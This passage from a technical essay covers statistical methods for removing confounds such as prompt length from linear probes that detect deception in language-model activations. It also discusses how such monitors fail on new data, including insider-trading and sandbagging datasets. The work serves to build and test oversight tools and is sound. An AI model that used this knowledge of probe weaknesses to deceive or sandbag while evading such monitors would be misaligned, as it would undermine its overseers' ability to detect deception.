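With $\Lambda = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the authorship example, the odds of deception are 4 for all long prompts and 9 for long prompts written by a model, a ratio of 2.25. No other group differs by a larger factor, so $\Lambda = 2.25$.

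The plain weight of a deceptive prompt is $1/e = 1 + (1-e)/e$. If the true odds differ from the estimated ones by up to a factor $\Lambda$, the correct weight is

$$1 + z_i\,\frac{1 - e(C_i)}{e(C_i)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda} \le z_i \le \Lambda,$$

with an unknown $z_i$ for each prompt. A computer then finds the values of $z_i$ that make the weighted average outcome as high or as low as possible. Zhao and colleagues show that the highest average always comes from setting $z_i = \Lambda$ above some outcome threshold and $z_i = 1/\Lambda$ below it, so trying each possible threshold is enough. They repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to allow for sampling error.

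This method needs a single number as the outcome, so for a probe we can fix a direction $w$ and use the score $w \cdot x$. We should fit $w$ on other prompts, because a probe with thousands of dimensions separates its own training examples too well. Any fixed probe works, including a discriminative one. The method then gives a range for how much deception itself changes the score.

In the original example without authorship, the weighted direction is $u$. Deceptive prompts score 1 higher than honest ones on average, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian noise, $\Lambda = 2$ gives a range of about 0.45 to 1.55 for the average difference. The range reaches zero at about $\Lambda = 3.5$.

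The true size of $\Lambda$ cannot be determined from the data, but measured confounds help show whether 3.5 is large. Knowing that a prompt is long raises the odds of deception from 1 to 4, so a hidden property as closely tied to deception as length could account for the entire difference in the worst case, where that property also sorts prompts almost perfectly by score.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity to Unobserved Confounding in Studies with Factor-structured Outcomes*, avoid this pessimism by using many outcomes together. A hidden confound that affects several outcomes makes them vary together, and a factor model can estimate this shared variation. For a yes-or-no label, the error in the estimated effect along a direction $a$ is at most

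$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1 - R^2}}\;s_a.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label's variance after accounting for the measured confounds, $R^2$ is the share of that variance that the hidden confound explains, and $s_a$ is the standard deviation that shared variation adds to scores along $a$. With authorship hidden, $\sigma = 0.4$, $R^2 = 0.0625$ and $s_h = 1.45$, so the bound along $h$ is 0.94, which equals the actual error. There is no shared variation along $u$, so the bound there is zero.

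Real activations share a lot of variation unrelated to the label. The factor model cannot separate the part that comes from confounds, so the bound may be much too wide. The factor model also assumes that a few factors explain all the correlations between outcomes, which is doubtful for a network's activations. The analyst still has to choose $R^2$, again by comparison with measured properties.

### Negative controls

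A *negative control* tests for an effect that is known to be impossible, which can sometimes show whether a hidden confound exists. A sensitivity analysis cannot show this. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, describe a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. After adjustment for known confounders, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of going to hospital with influenza after the flu season, and a 17% lower risk of going to hospital with an injury. Since a flu vaccine does not prevent injuries, the adjustment had probably missed a difference between the groups, such as how carefully people look after their health.

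Injury is a *negative control outcome*, which the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounds can. Shi and colleagues recommend using the order of events to find such outcomes, because a treatment cannot affect what happened before it. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at one token doesn't depend on later tokens. If the deception occurs in a model's answer, the activations on the question make a good control. After weighting on length, the two classes should have the same mean activation on the question, apart from sampling error. A difference larger than random relabelling produces would show that the questions differ in something besides length.

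This control doesn't suit every dataset. If a prompt opens with an instruction to lie, there are no earlier tokens to compare. If the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should lie, activations at the end of the question may already reflect whether it will, and a difference there would not indicate a confound. Finding no difference is also weak evidence that there is no confound, because one confined to the answers, such as their style, would not appear in the questions.

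A *negative control exposure* is a variable that cannot affect the outcome. A prompt's batch number is one example, because it is not part of the network's input. If activations still differ between batches among prompts with the same label and length, the batches must differ in some way that was not recorded.

A negative control can also narrow the sensitivity bounds. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, hidden confounding explained half of the variance in treatment, and a single control outcome was enough to show that the confounding explained at least 37%. With enough data, they could have recovered the exact effect for two outcomes that the hidden factors affected in the same pattern as the control, but the bounds barely narrowed for three outcomes that depended on unrelated factors.

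Researchers also run controls with false labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives each word a random part of speech and retrains the probe, which would learn these labels as well as the true ones if it had only memorised words. *Represented but misread* (2026) shuffles the labels within groups of texts from the same source. Any accuracy that remains after shuffling cannot come from the concept, but these controls do not detect a confound that accompanies the true label within each source.

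### Tests on new sources

A probe that relies on the quirks of one dataset should do worse on another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either deceived someone or told the truth. They then tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception.

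A drop like this could mean either that the probe learned a confound or that deception looks different in the new data. To test for a shared signal, Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into 100 principal components and searched for a small set that worked on each target. With 8 to 15 components, a probe still fitted to role-play labels came close to the target-trained probes on the two harder datasets. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transfers, which the ordinary probe had missed.

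The search used labels from the target datasets, which someone building a monitor may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component and judge how well it would generalise. Using only the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Only one of the five components that the original probe relied on most received the top rating. This suggests that the probe had learned surface features of the role-play texts, although Yoo and Skapars did not test what the components do inside the model.

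New sources can also be harder for reasons unrelated to confounds. Kramár and colleagues note that long contexts and conversations with many turns are difficult for language models, so it is unsurprising that probes struggle there too. Measuring accuracy in each cell of the new data helps to distinguish a general loss of performance from reliance on a particular property.

A probe's success on a new source is convincing only if the suspected confound relates to the label differently there. If the same language model wrote the deceptive prompts in both datasets, a probe that recognises that model's style will pass. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built test sets that reverse suspected associations. In addition to the set with the formatting rule, they made one where the model gives the true answer a lower probability than the false one, and another where the true answer contradicts the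 beliefs of the character the model is playing. Each of the eight earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B did poorly on at least one of the three sets.

On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking the model whether it lied had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three suspected confounds. But its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the instructions for a persona with false beliefs. Something other than those confounds apparently caused this low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

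## Weighting compared with matching, regressing out and erasing

Weighting leaves the prompts and their activations unchanged. Someone who has recorded a confound can instead discard some prompts, write new ones, or subtract the confound's contribution from the activations. In the example with 1,000 prompts, all of these methods make the probe rely less on length, but two of the most common ones overcorrect, and their probes treat a long prompt as a sign of honesty.

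### Matching and subsampling

Subsampling discards prompts at random until every cell has 100. The mean difference among the remaining 400 prompts is $u$ on average, as with weighting, but less precise. Subsampling also works for a discriminative probe on separable data.

Matching pairs each deceptive prompt with an honest one of the same length. If each prompt can belong to only one pair, there are 100 long pairs and 100 short ones, again 400 prompts in total. If honest prompts can be reused, all 400 long deceptive prompts get a partner, and each long honest prompt is used four times. Matching with reuse is a form of weighting in which each honest prompt's weight is the number of times it is used, and it estimates the average effect for the deceptive prompts.

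Repeating the subsampling and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. The brain-imaging study *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* balanced its trials this way and ran its analysis on 100 random subsets. For a mean-difference probe, averaging over many subsets gives the weighted mean difference, because each prompt in a small cell appears in every subset and each prompt in a large cell appears in a quarter of them. For a discriminative probe on separable data, averaging the individual fits keeps their balance and cancels some of their noise.

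Subsampling can distort accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Accuracy after subsampling was too high, and they used simulations to trace this to the removal of people who were hard to classify. Subsampling doesn't always cause this bias, since in the example a probe that reads only deception is 69% accurate on both the full 1,000 prompts and the balanced 400.

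### Writing the missing prompts

Snoek and colleagues consider it ideal to balance a dataset before collecting it. For example, a researcher studying how the brain distinguishes faces from houses can choose pictures with similar brightness and texture in both categories. They note that this is often impossible with people, whose brain size is unknown until the scan. Prompts are easier to produce, and their length is known immediately. Writing 300 more prompts for each small cell would give four cells of 400 and an effective sample size of 1,600.

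The new prompts partly determine what the probe learns. In a study of skin cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change the meaning of a concept direction. New long honest prompts should therefore resemble the honest prompts that a monitor will have to tell apart from lies, rather than filler text. Training and test sets also need to be balanced separately. If a random split of a balanced dataset puts extra short deceptive prompts in the test set, the training set has too few of them, and the two sets contain opposite associations.

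A stricter design uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything the two prompts share, such as authorship if the same person writes both. Unlike the other methods compared here, this cancels shared confounds even if nobody recorded them.

Pairs can also give more precise estimates. Suppose that 80% of the noise variance comes from content that both versions share, such as the topic. The average difference over $n$ pairs then has variance $2 \times 0.2/n$ in each direction, compared with $2/n$ for $n$ unrelated prompts in each class. So 100 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 unpaired prompts in balanced cells. But such pairs are hard to write for a concept like deception.

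### Regressing the confound out

*Confound regression* predicts each number in the activation from the confound and subtracts the prediction. In the example, long prompts have a mean activation of $3v + 0.8u$, because 80% of them are deceptive, and short ones have a mean of $0.2u$. The regression attributes the whole difference, $3v + 0.6u$, to length and subtracts it from every long prompt. Long prompts make up 80% of the deceptive class and 20% of the honest one, so the new mean difference is

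$$(u + 1.8v) - 0.6\,(3v + 0.6u) = 0.64\,u.$$

The length part is gone, and the direction is correct. The factor 0.64 is $1 - r^2$, where $r = 0.6$ is the correlation between deception and length. The factor approaches 0 as $r$ approaches 1, which is why Sahoo and colleagues' second probe fell to chance when benchmark and reasoning type coincided.

The corrected activations are less satisfactory than the direction. Their cell means are $0.4u$ for long deceptive prompts, $u$ for short deceptive ones, $-0.6u$ for long honest ones and $0$ for short honest ones. Among prompts with the same label, long ones now score lower on average than short ones, by 0.6 times the effect of deception. A probe that scores corrected activations is right about 58% of the time in the large cells and 79% in the small ones. It also requires the length of each new prompt.

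Both problems disappear if the probe learns its direction from the corrected activations but scores the original ones. Including the label in the regression also solves them, because length then accounts only for differences among prompts with the same label. The coefficients are then $u$ for deception and $3v$ for length. If length is categorical, the coefficient for deception equals the mean difference under overlap weights. This regression still works with one empty cell if length has the same effect in both classes.

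A third possibility is to give the probe the confound as an extra input. In the example, a logistic regression on activations and length learns exactly $u$, plus a term that adds 2.77 for long prompts, the difference in the log-odds of deception between the two lengths. Dropping that term leaves a probe that doesn't need length as an input. Snoek and colleagues warn against judging such a model by its accuracy, because the extra input improves predictions by itself.

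They also found that confound regression can push accuracy below chance if it is fitted on the whole dataset, including the test examples. They solved this by fitting the regression only on the training part of each split, then applying it to the test part.

### Why classifiers can still use the confound

This kind of regression equalises only the mean activations of long and short prompts. Suppose that long prompts also vary more in some direction, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 1 for short prompts. After the correction, a prompt 3 units from the centre in that direction has about a 94% probability of being long, and therefore about a 76% probability of being deceptive. A linear probe can't use this, because such prompts are equally common on both sides of the centre, but a nonlinear classifier can. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study by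 Dinga and colleagues for the general problem that linear adjustment can leave information about the confound in features that are not normally distributed.

Hamdan and colleagues show that the adjustment can even add such information. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in 50% of short prompts and 51% of long ones. Subtracting these averages turns the values 0 and 1 into −0.50 and 0.50 for short prompts and −0.51 and 0.49 for long ones. Short and long prompts now have no values in common, so the adjusted feature is enough to tell them apart perfectly, even though the original feature was almost unrelated to length.

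One test on bank customers used the label itself as the confound, the most extreme case possible. Removing it raised the AUROC of a small decision tree from 0.75 to 0.98, although the typical feature correlated at 0.99 with its original version. With shuffled features, which contain no real information, the AUROC was still 0.99.

The same thing happened in a realistic application, predicting attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from the speech of 126 people. Removing depression scores raised the AUROC from 0.71 without any correction to 0.91. With shuffled features it was still 0.84, so most of the apparent success came from leaked information about depression.

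Linear models showed no such leakage in these tests, so the risk mainly concerns the more elaborate probes that some monitors use. A simple check is to shuffle the features before the correction. If accuracy afterwards is above chance, the correction has leaked the confound.

### Erasing the confound's direction

Concept erasure removes a direction from the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the unwanted property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the groups with and without the property have the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, for the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the groups share a mean, a constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

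The groups here are long and short prompts. If $k$ is the difference between their means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the LEACE correction is

$$x \;\to\; x - k\,\frac{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \bar{x})}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k}.$$

Of the corrections that equalise the means, erasure changes the activations least on average. Unlike confound regression, it treats every prompt the same way, so it doesn't require measuring the confound at test time. The correction can also be built into the probe's direction in advance.

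In the unweighted example, $k = 3v + 0.6u$, which contains part of the concept. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem for classifiers, which also use the main concept when they learn to predict something correlated with it. Plain orthogonal projection, the simplest way to erase $k$, leaves only one direction in the plane of $u$ and $v$:

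$$0.98\,u - 0.20\,v.$$

Deception raises the score along this direction by 0.98, and length lowers it by 0.59. The probe classifies about 58% of prompts correctly in the large cells and 78% in the small ones. It misses long deceptive prompts most often, whereas the original probe missed short ones.

Choosing a different projection does not help. Any linear correction that sends $3v + 0.6u$ to zero must send $3v$ to $-0.6$ times whatever it sends $u$ to, so after correction the effect of length is always $-0.6$ times the effect of deception. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If concept and confound are associated, erasing the confound from the whole population forces every useful linear score to depend on the confound among examples with the same label. Long prompts are more often deceptive, so a score that detects deception can have the same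 average for long and short prompts only if length lowers it among prompts with the same label.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the concept by requiring the correction to preserve the covariance between the activations and the concept label. But they also prove that a retrained, unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions under every projection that erases the same direction. The theorem requires a unique best fit, so it doesn't cover separable data. The choice of projection can also matter if the classifier is regularised or isn't retrained.

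He and colleagues tested erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. On the original activations of a medical image network, a linear probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.907, and treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones. After erasure with LEACE, the AUROC was 0.731, and treated cases had become harder to detect, as the theory predicts.

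An older method, *iterative nullspace projection*, can remove more of the information about deception. *Null It Out* (2020) describes training a classifier for the unwanted property, projecting out its direction and repeating, because a new classifier can often still find the property. For the 1,000 prompts, the first length classifier learns roughly $3v + 0.52u$. Projecting out that direction leaves a slight difference between long and short prompts along $0.99u - 0.17v$. A second round would remove this direction too, and with it all remaining information about deception.

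Later work favours a single projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word representations with one projection along the mean difference. This worked about as well as the 35 iterations used in earlier work and changed the rest of the space less. In *LEACE*, 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions from a language model's activations, but parts of speech were still detectable. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which a linear classifier could no longer detect parts of speech.

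### Combining erasure with weighting

In the weighted sample, half of the prompts of each length are deceptive, so the concept cancels from the difference between long and short prompts. This difference is $3v$, so erasing that direction removes only $v$. An ordinary mean difference on the corrected activations is then $u$. The weights are needed only to find the direction to erase, not to fit the probe. Because erasure changes the activations, it can also affect a discriminative probe on separable data.

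Combining weighting with erasing is more useful when the concept and confound directions overlap. With $u \cdot v = 0.5$, both weighted probes remained sensitive to length. Erasing $v$ gives $u - 0.5v$, which is not sensitive to length.

He and colleagues reach the same goal without weights. Their version of LEACE finds the difference between examples with and without the confound within each label, and removes both differences. In the example, both differences are $3v$. If length affects deceptive and honest prompts differently, the method removes two directions, whereas a single weighted estimate would remove only their average. On the chest X-rays, the method reduced the loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042.

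The new method's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association between the concept and the confound. Another test used 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated, in photographs of celebrities. For the third of pairs with the weakest association, the new method did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Neither method hid the confound from nonlinear classifiers, which could still identify chest tubes at an AUROC of about 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis.

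Erasure also requires a good estimate of the direction. In the 5,120-dimensional example with the original effect sizes, the length direction estimated from the weighted prompts has a cosine of only about 0.47 with $v$. If the deception direction is estimated from the same prompts, erasure makes the probe worse. The weighted mean difference alone is almost insensitive to length, but after erasure long prompts score about 4.2 higher than short ones, compared with an effect of 1 for deception.

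This happens because the probe partly memorises its training prompts, especially those in the small cells, which have the largest weights. It scores short deceptive prompts too high and long honest prompts too low, so among training prompts with the same label, longer ones appear to score lower. Erasure then corrects an error that doesn't exist in new data. Estimating the length direction from separate prompts avoids the problem, and those prompts could all be honest if length affects deceptive prompts in the same way.

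### Making concept directions orthogonal

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) learn the directions for several concepts together. They minimise the usual fitting error plus $\alpha$ times an overlap penalty, which grows as the cosines between directions move away from zero.

In the unweighted example, the mean differences for deception, $u + 1.8v$, and length, $3v + 0.6u$, have a cosine of 0.95, although the true directions are orthogonal. Subtracting from the first its overlap with the second again gives a multiple of $0.98u - 0.20v$, so the probe's score falls as length increases. Adjusting both directions works better. Replacing them with $u$ and $3v$ changes them by a total squared distance of $1.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 3.60$, compared with 3.85 for moving the deception direction alone. No other orthogonal pair is closer, so a joint fit with a strong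 penalty on their overlap recovers the true directions without any weights.

That success depends on the true directions being orthogonal. If $u \cdot v = 0.5$, the joint fit gives a deception direction about 27 degrees away from $u$. Length changes the score along this direction only 0.15 times as much as deception does, so the direction detects deception well but poorly describes how the network represents it. Adding this direction to the activations would not have the same effect as adding $u$.

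Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on 40 attributes in photographs of faces and on synthetic birds. The directions became almost orthogonal and the average AUROC changed little, but accuracy fell for some attributes, most of all "young", and rose for others. A very large $\alpha$ sharply lowered the AUROC because the penalty then outweighed the fit.

They also added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to about half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. A network trained on these images relied on the timestamp to recognise blond hair. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from its activations helped slightly on images with timestamps but reduced accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonalised direction gave good results on both. This supports using the method to edit a network, though the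 timestamp and the box were added artificially and are probably easier to separate than deception and writing style.

### The methods side by side

The table compares mean-difference probes on the 1,000 prompts, ignoring sampling error. The second column gives the effect of length on the score divided by the effect of deception when the directions are orthogonal, and the third gives the same ratio when $u \cdot v = 0.5$. Zero is ideal for a detector, and a negative ratio means length and deception shift the score in opposite directions.

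| Method | Length effect, orthogonal | Length effect, overlapping | What it gives up | What it assumes | Length needed at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.4 | 3.6 | Nothing | Same association in deployment | No |
| Weighting | 0 | 1.5 | Precision (worth 640 prompts) | Prompts in all four cells | No |
| Subsampling | 0 | 1.5 | 600 prompts | Prompts in all four cells | No |
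| Writing new prompts | 0 | 1.5 | Time and effort | New prompts introduce no new confounds | No |
| Regressing out, corrected activations | −0.6 | −0.6 | 36% of the concept difference | Linear effect of length, unrelated to deception | Yes |
| Erasing, unweighted data | −0.6 | −0.6 | The direction $3v + 0.6u$ | Length unrelated to deception | No |
| Erasing, weighted data | 0 | 0 | The direction $v$ | Prompts in all four cells, same length effect in both classes | No |
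| Joint orthogonalisation | 0 | 0.15 | Any real overlap between directions | Orthogonal true directions | No |

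## What experiments with weighted and balanced classifiers found

Most of the comparisons so far have used invented prompts with known concept and confound directions. Nobody knows these directions for real activations. Few experiments have tested propensity weights on a linear classifier, and the two most direct tests, both on brain images, led to opposite conclusions.

### Two studies of brain images

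Linn and colleagues proposed the weighted support vector machine and first tested it on simulated data. They generated two images for each of 300 people, one with a disease and one without, and gave each image 100 features. They trained a support vector machine on all the images and took its direction as the true one. They then kept one image per person, with the diseased image more likely to be kept for people with high values of the confound, and tried to recover the true direction from the remaining images.

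One study compared an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a weighted SVM, and two SVMs trained after regressing the confound out of each feature. Over 1,000 repetitions, the weighted SVM came closest to the true direction overall. It also had the highest median accuracy on new people among whom disease was unrelated to the confound. However, it had more outliers than the regression methods because a few people sometimes received very large weights by chance, and using stabilised weights helped only modestly.

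Linn and colleagues then studied 551 people from an Alzheimer's disease project, 327 with mild cognitive impairment and 224 healthy. The features were the volumes of 137 brain regions. Age was the confound, as the odds of impairment rose by about 6% with each year of age. Since nobody knows the true direction, they trained a reference classifier on pairs of impaired and healthy people of the same age, then measured how far each method's direction was from the reference direction. The distance was 0.76 without a correction, 0.56 or 0.58 after regressing out age, and 0.52 with weights.

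All three corrections moved the direction towards the reference, but weighting brought it only slightly closer than regression did, and the difference is reported without a margin of error. The reference came from matched pairs, a subset of the same 551 people, so it also has sampling error. The confounding was also mild. At 6% per year, the weights within each group would differ by a factor of only about two between the youngest and oldest people.

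Some of the improvement may come from a larger penalty on training errors rather than from balance. Plain weights average about 2, so they roughly double this penalty in a soft-margin machine unless $\kappa$ is halved to compensate. Training an unweighted machine with $\kappa$ doubled would have shown how much this matters.

Rao and colleagues found almost no benefit from weighting. In one experiment, they used brain scans to predict people's scores on a 30-point test for dementia, with gender as the confound. In the other, they predicted healthy people's ages, and the confound was which of two hospitals had made the scan. The target was associated with the confound in every training sample but not in the test samples. The first experiment had 157,026 features per scan but training samples of only 100 people, and the second had 210,539 features and training samples of 80.

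The table shows averages over eight training samples per experiment. The errors are mean squared errors. The gaps are differences in error between women and men, or between the two hospitals, calculated separately for low and high targets and then averaged.

| Method | Error, test score | Gap, gender | Error, age | Gap, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the confound | 8.02 | 4.79 | 30.08 | 5.47 |
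| Weighting | 8.02 | 4.56 | 29.91 | 5.28 |
| Regressing out | 7.94 | 6.20 | 31.66 | 15.97 |
| Confound as an extra input | 8.43 | 4.84 | 31.54 | 8.86 |

Regressing out the confound left the largest gaps and shifted errors in the opposite direction to the training association, the same kind of overcorrection as in the 1,000 prompts. Weighting made the gaps slightly smaller but hardly changed the errors. Lower errors were possible, since every method had them when the training samples lacked the association.

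The weights did make the training samples more balanced. Yet in 9 of the 16 samples, the weighted model made exactly the same predictions as the unweighted one. The formula for its predictions suggests why. For a new scan, the model predicts

$$f = k\,(K + \sigma^2 W^{-1})^{-1}\,y,$$

where $y$ lists the training targets, $K$ contains the similarities between training scans, $k$ contains the new scan's similarities to them, and $W$ has the weights on its diagonal. The weights appear only in a product with $\sigma^2$, the noise variance that the method estimates from the data. If that estimate is close to zero, the model fits every training target exactly and the weights drop out, as they do for a classifier on separable data.

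In each sample, the largest weight was between 2 and 8 times the smallest, and in one case 31 times. Because the weights differed this much, identical predictions point to an estimate of $\sigma^2$ near zero. Rao and colleagues predicted test scores as whole numbers, so rounding may have hidden small differences. But they didn't round the ages, and six of the eight age models were still identical. They suspect that the very high dimension weakened the weights.

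### Dimension, aim or measure

The two studies also had different aims, but this is not enough to explain their disagreement. Linn and colleagues wanted to find the pattern that a disease leaves in the brain, while Rao and colleagues wanted accurate predictions for people in whom target and confound are unrelated. In their simulation, Linn and colleagues also measured accuracy on such people, and weighting improved it.

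The choice of measure is not either. Measuring the distance between directions can reveal changes that barely affect accuracy, so it might have shown some benefit in the seven samples where weighting changed the predictions. In the other nine, the predictions did not change, so no measure based on them could have shown a difference.

That leaves dimension as the most likely explanation. Linn and colleagues had about 0.33 features per person in the simulation and 0.25 in the real data, whereas Rao and colleagues had roughly 1,600 and 2,600. The studies also differed in their confounds and in whether the target was a yes-or-no label or a number, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Rao and colleagues repeated their experiments with only 116 features, but that was still more than the number of people in each training sample. A better test would use the same scans with far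 fewer features than people.

A probe trained on 5,120-dimensional activations from 1,000 prompts has about five features per prompt, far fewer than in the study by Rao and colleagues but still enough to fit every training label.

### Retraining the last layer of a classifier

Research on image classifiers offers more evidence, because the last layer of a classifier is a linear probe on the activations of the layer before it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed training a network as usual, then refitting only the last layer on a small dataset with cells of equal size. They argued that the network learns the real features well enough despite the confound, and that only the last layer relies too heavily on the wrong ones.

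*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared specialised methods with plain subsampling and reweighting of classes and cells. The simple methods matched the best accuracy in the worst cell, trained faster and needed no extra settings. The paper also found that knowing each example's cell mattered more for choosing between models than for training them. For a probe, this suggests labelling confounds in the held-out prompts first when such labels are scarce.

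Subsampling and reweighting can give different results in large models. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on imbalanced data had found reweighting at least as effective as subsampling. In their own experiments, enlarging the model raised the worst-cell error with reweighting and lowered it with subsampling. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose mix of sources changes, cites a theoretical explanation by Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023). A classifier with the widest possible margin depends on the most extreme examples. A large cell usually contains more of these than a small one, so it can push the boundary towards the small cell unless subsampling removes the difference.

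Stabilised weights and equal cells both make the label and confound independent, but equal cells also force each label and each confound value to make up half of the data. The two methods are equivalent for the 1,000 prompts only because half of them are deceptive and half are long. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples have the confound, 80 in one class and 20 in the other, and that the classes are equally large. Stabilised weights keep the confound at 10% and have an effective sample size of about 943. Weighting the cells equally reduces the effective sample size to about 239, and subsampling to equal cells leaves only 80 examples. Results for equal cells may therefore understate how well stabilised weights could work when the confound is rare.

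Balancing doesn't guarantee that the new last layer ignores the confound. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst cell but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. We would expect this when the concept and confound directions overlap, because a classifier fitted to a balanced sample can then still respond to the confound.

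Stromberg and colleagues tested weights on last layers, but they weighted the rarer class rather than the rarer cells. One task was to recognise straight hair, which appeared in 21% of their celebrity photographs. With 1,000 retraining examples, the usual weight, which is the ratio of class sizes, should have been close to ideal, but it wasn't the best choice. One possible reason they suggest is that the retraining and test data differed slightly. Even where the theory favours the standard weights, it seems wise to try a few others on held-out data.

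### Whitening before the fit

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that changes the activations instead of the weights. A support vector machine prefers a small $w$, and along a direction in which activations vary a lot, a small component of $w$ is enough to move the scores. The machine therefore favours high-variance directions, and confounds often lie along them. *Whitening* removes this preference for high-variance directions by rescaling the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It works without knowledge of what the confound is.

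Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three datasets. The first contains photographs of birds, with the background as the confound. The second contains photographs of celebrities, with gender as the confound for hair colour. The third, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify how the second sentence relates to the first. Its confound is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The probes used last-layer activations from ResNet-50 for images and from the language model BERT for sentences.

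Whitening raised the bird probe's accuracy in the worst cell by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on the celebrity photographs, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not correspond to high-variance directions, and that a classifier may need those words to judge how two sentences relate.

They also combined whitening with two existing ways of retraining the last layer. One fits the layer to a subsample with cells of equal size, and the other weights examples according to the original network's predictions. Whitening improved both methods on the bird photographs but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

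The MultiNLI experiment with equal cells is the closest of these to a balanced probe on a language model. But Holstege and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on the same task, so its last layer was adapted to the label. They also designed the comparison to show what whitening adds to balancing, not the effect of balancing alone.

Whitening may do little for probes trained on very few prompts. Holstege and colleagues prove that, with more dimensions than examples and equally large classes, a support vector machine on whitened data gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the 5,120-dimensional example, an ordinary support vector machine already gives nearly all of the 1,000 prompts that margin. Whitening with the sample covariance would therefore leave the probe's direction almost unchanged, and its length part would be about 1.3 times its deception part.

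In their simulation, whitening greatly reduces reliance on the confound, but the two classes are much further apart along the concept direction than in the example (20 standard deviations instead of one). In their experiments on real data, they also used an adjusted estimate of the covariance, which can behave differently from the sample covariance.

### Balancing inside language models

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, balanced the training data for language-model probes by discarding examples rather than weighting them. They tested whether when a model learned something could be determined from its activations. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about one group of aliases after another. With six groups, logistic-regression probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy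 on aliases not used to train the probes.

The probes might have been detecting something simpler, such as larger activations or greater confidence for recently learned aliases. To check, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two groups and chose 13 statistics to balance. Six described the activation, including its length and largest entry, and seven described the model's output, including its uncertainty about the next token. They balanced the six activation statistics together and the seven output statistics together, but never all 13 at once.

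The procedure divided each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of aliases from the two groups in every combination of bins. Six statistics with 15 bins each give more than 11 million combinations, but there were only about 12,800 training aliases. Exact balancing can therefore discard a lot of data, which lowers accuracy by itself. To control for this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random subset of the same size.

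Balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random discarding did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the output statistics had a larger effect at the same two positions. A further test sampled 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of how confident and varied they were. This reduced accuracy by up to several percentage points at most positions, so the signal may overlap with confidence without being the same thing.

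The comparison with random subsets would be useful in any test of a balanced probe. But the 13 statistics are not confounds in the causal sense, because they come after the label. The aliases were random, and probes on the model before fine-tuning performed at chance, so the groups did not start with any difference that a probe could detect. If later training makes activation vectors longer, that change is part of the training's effect. The experiment shows that probes can mostly do without these statistics, but it does not show whether balancing removes a confound that was present from the start.

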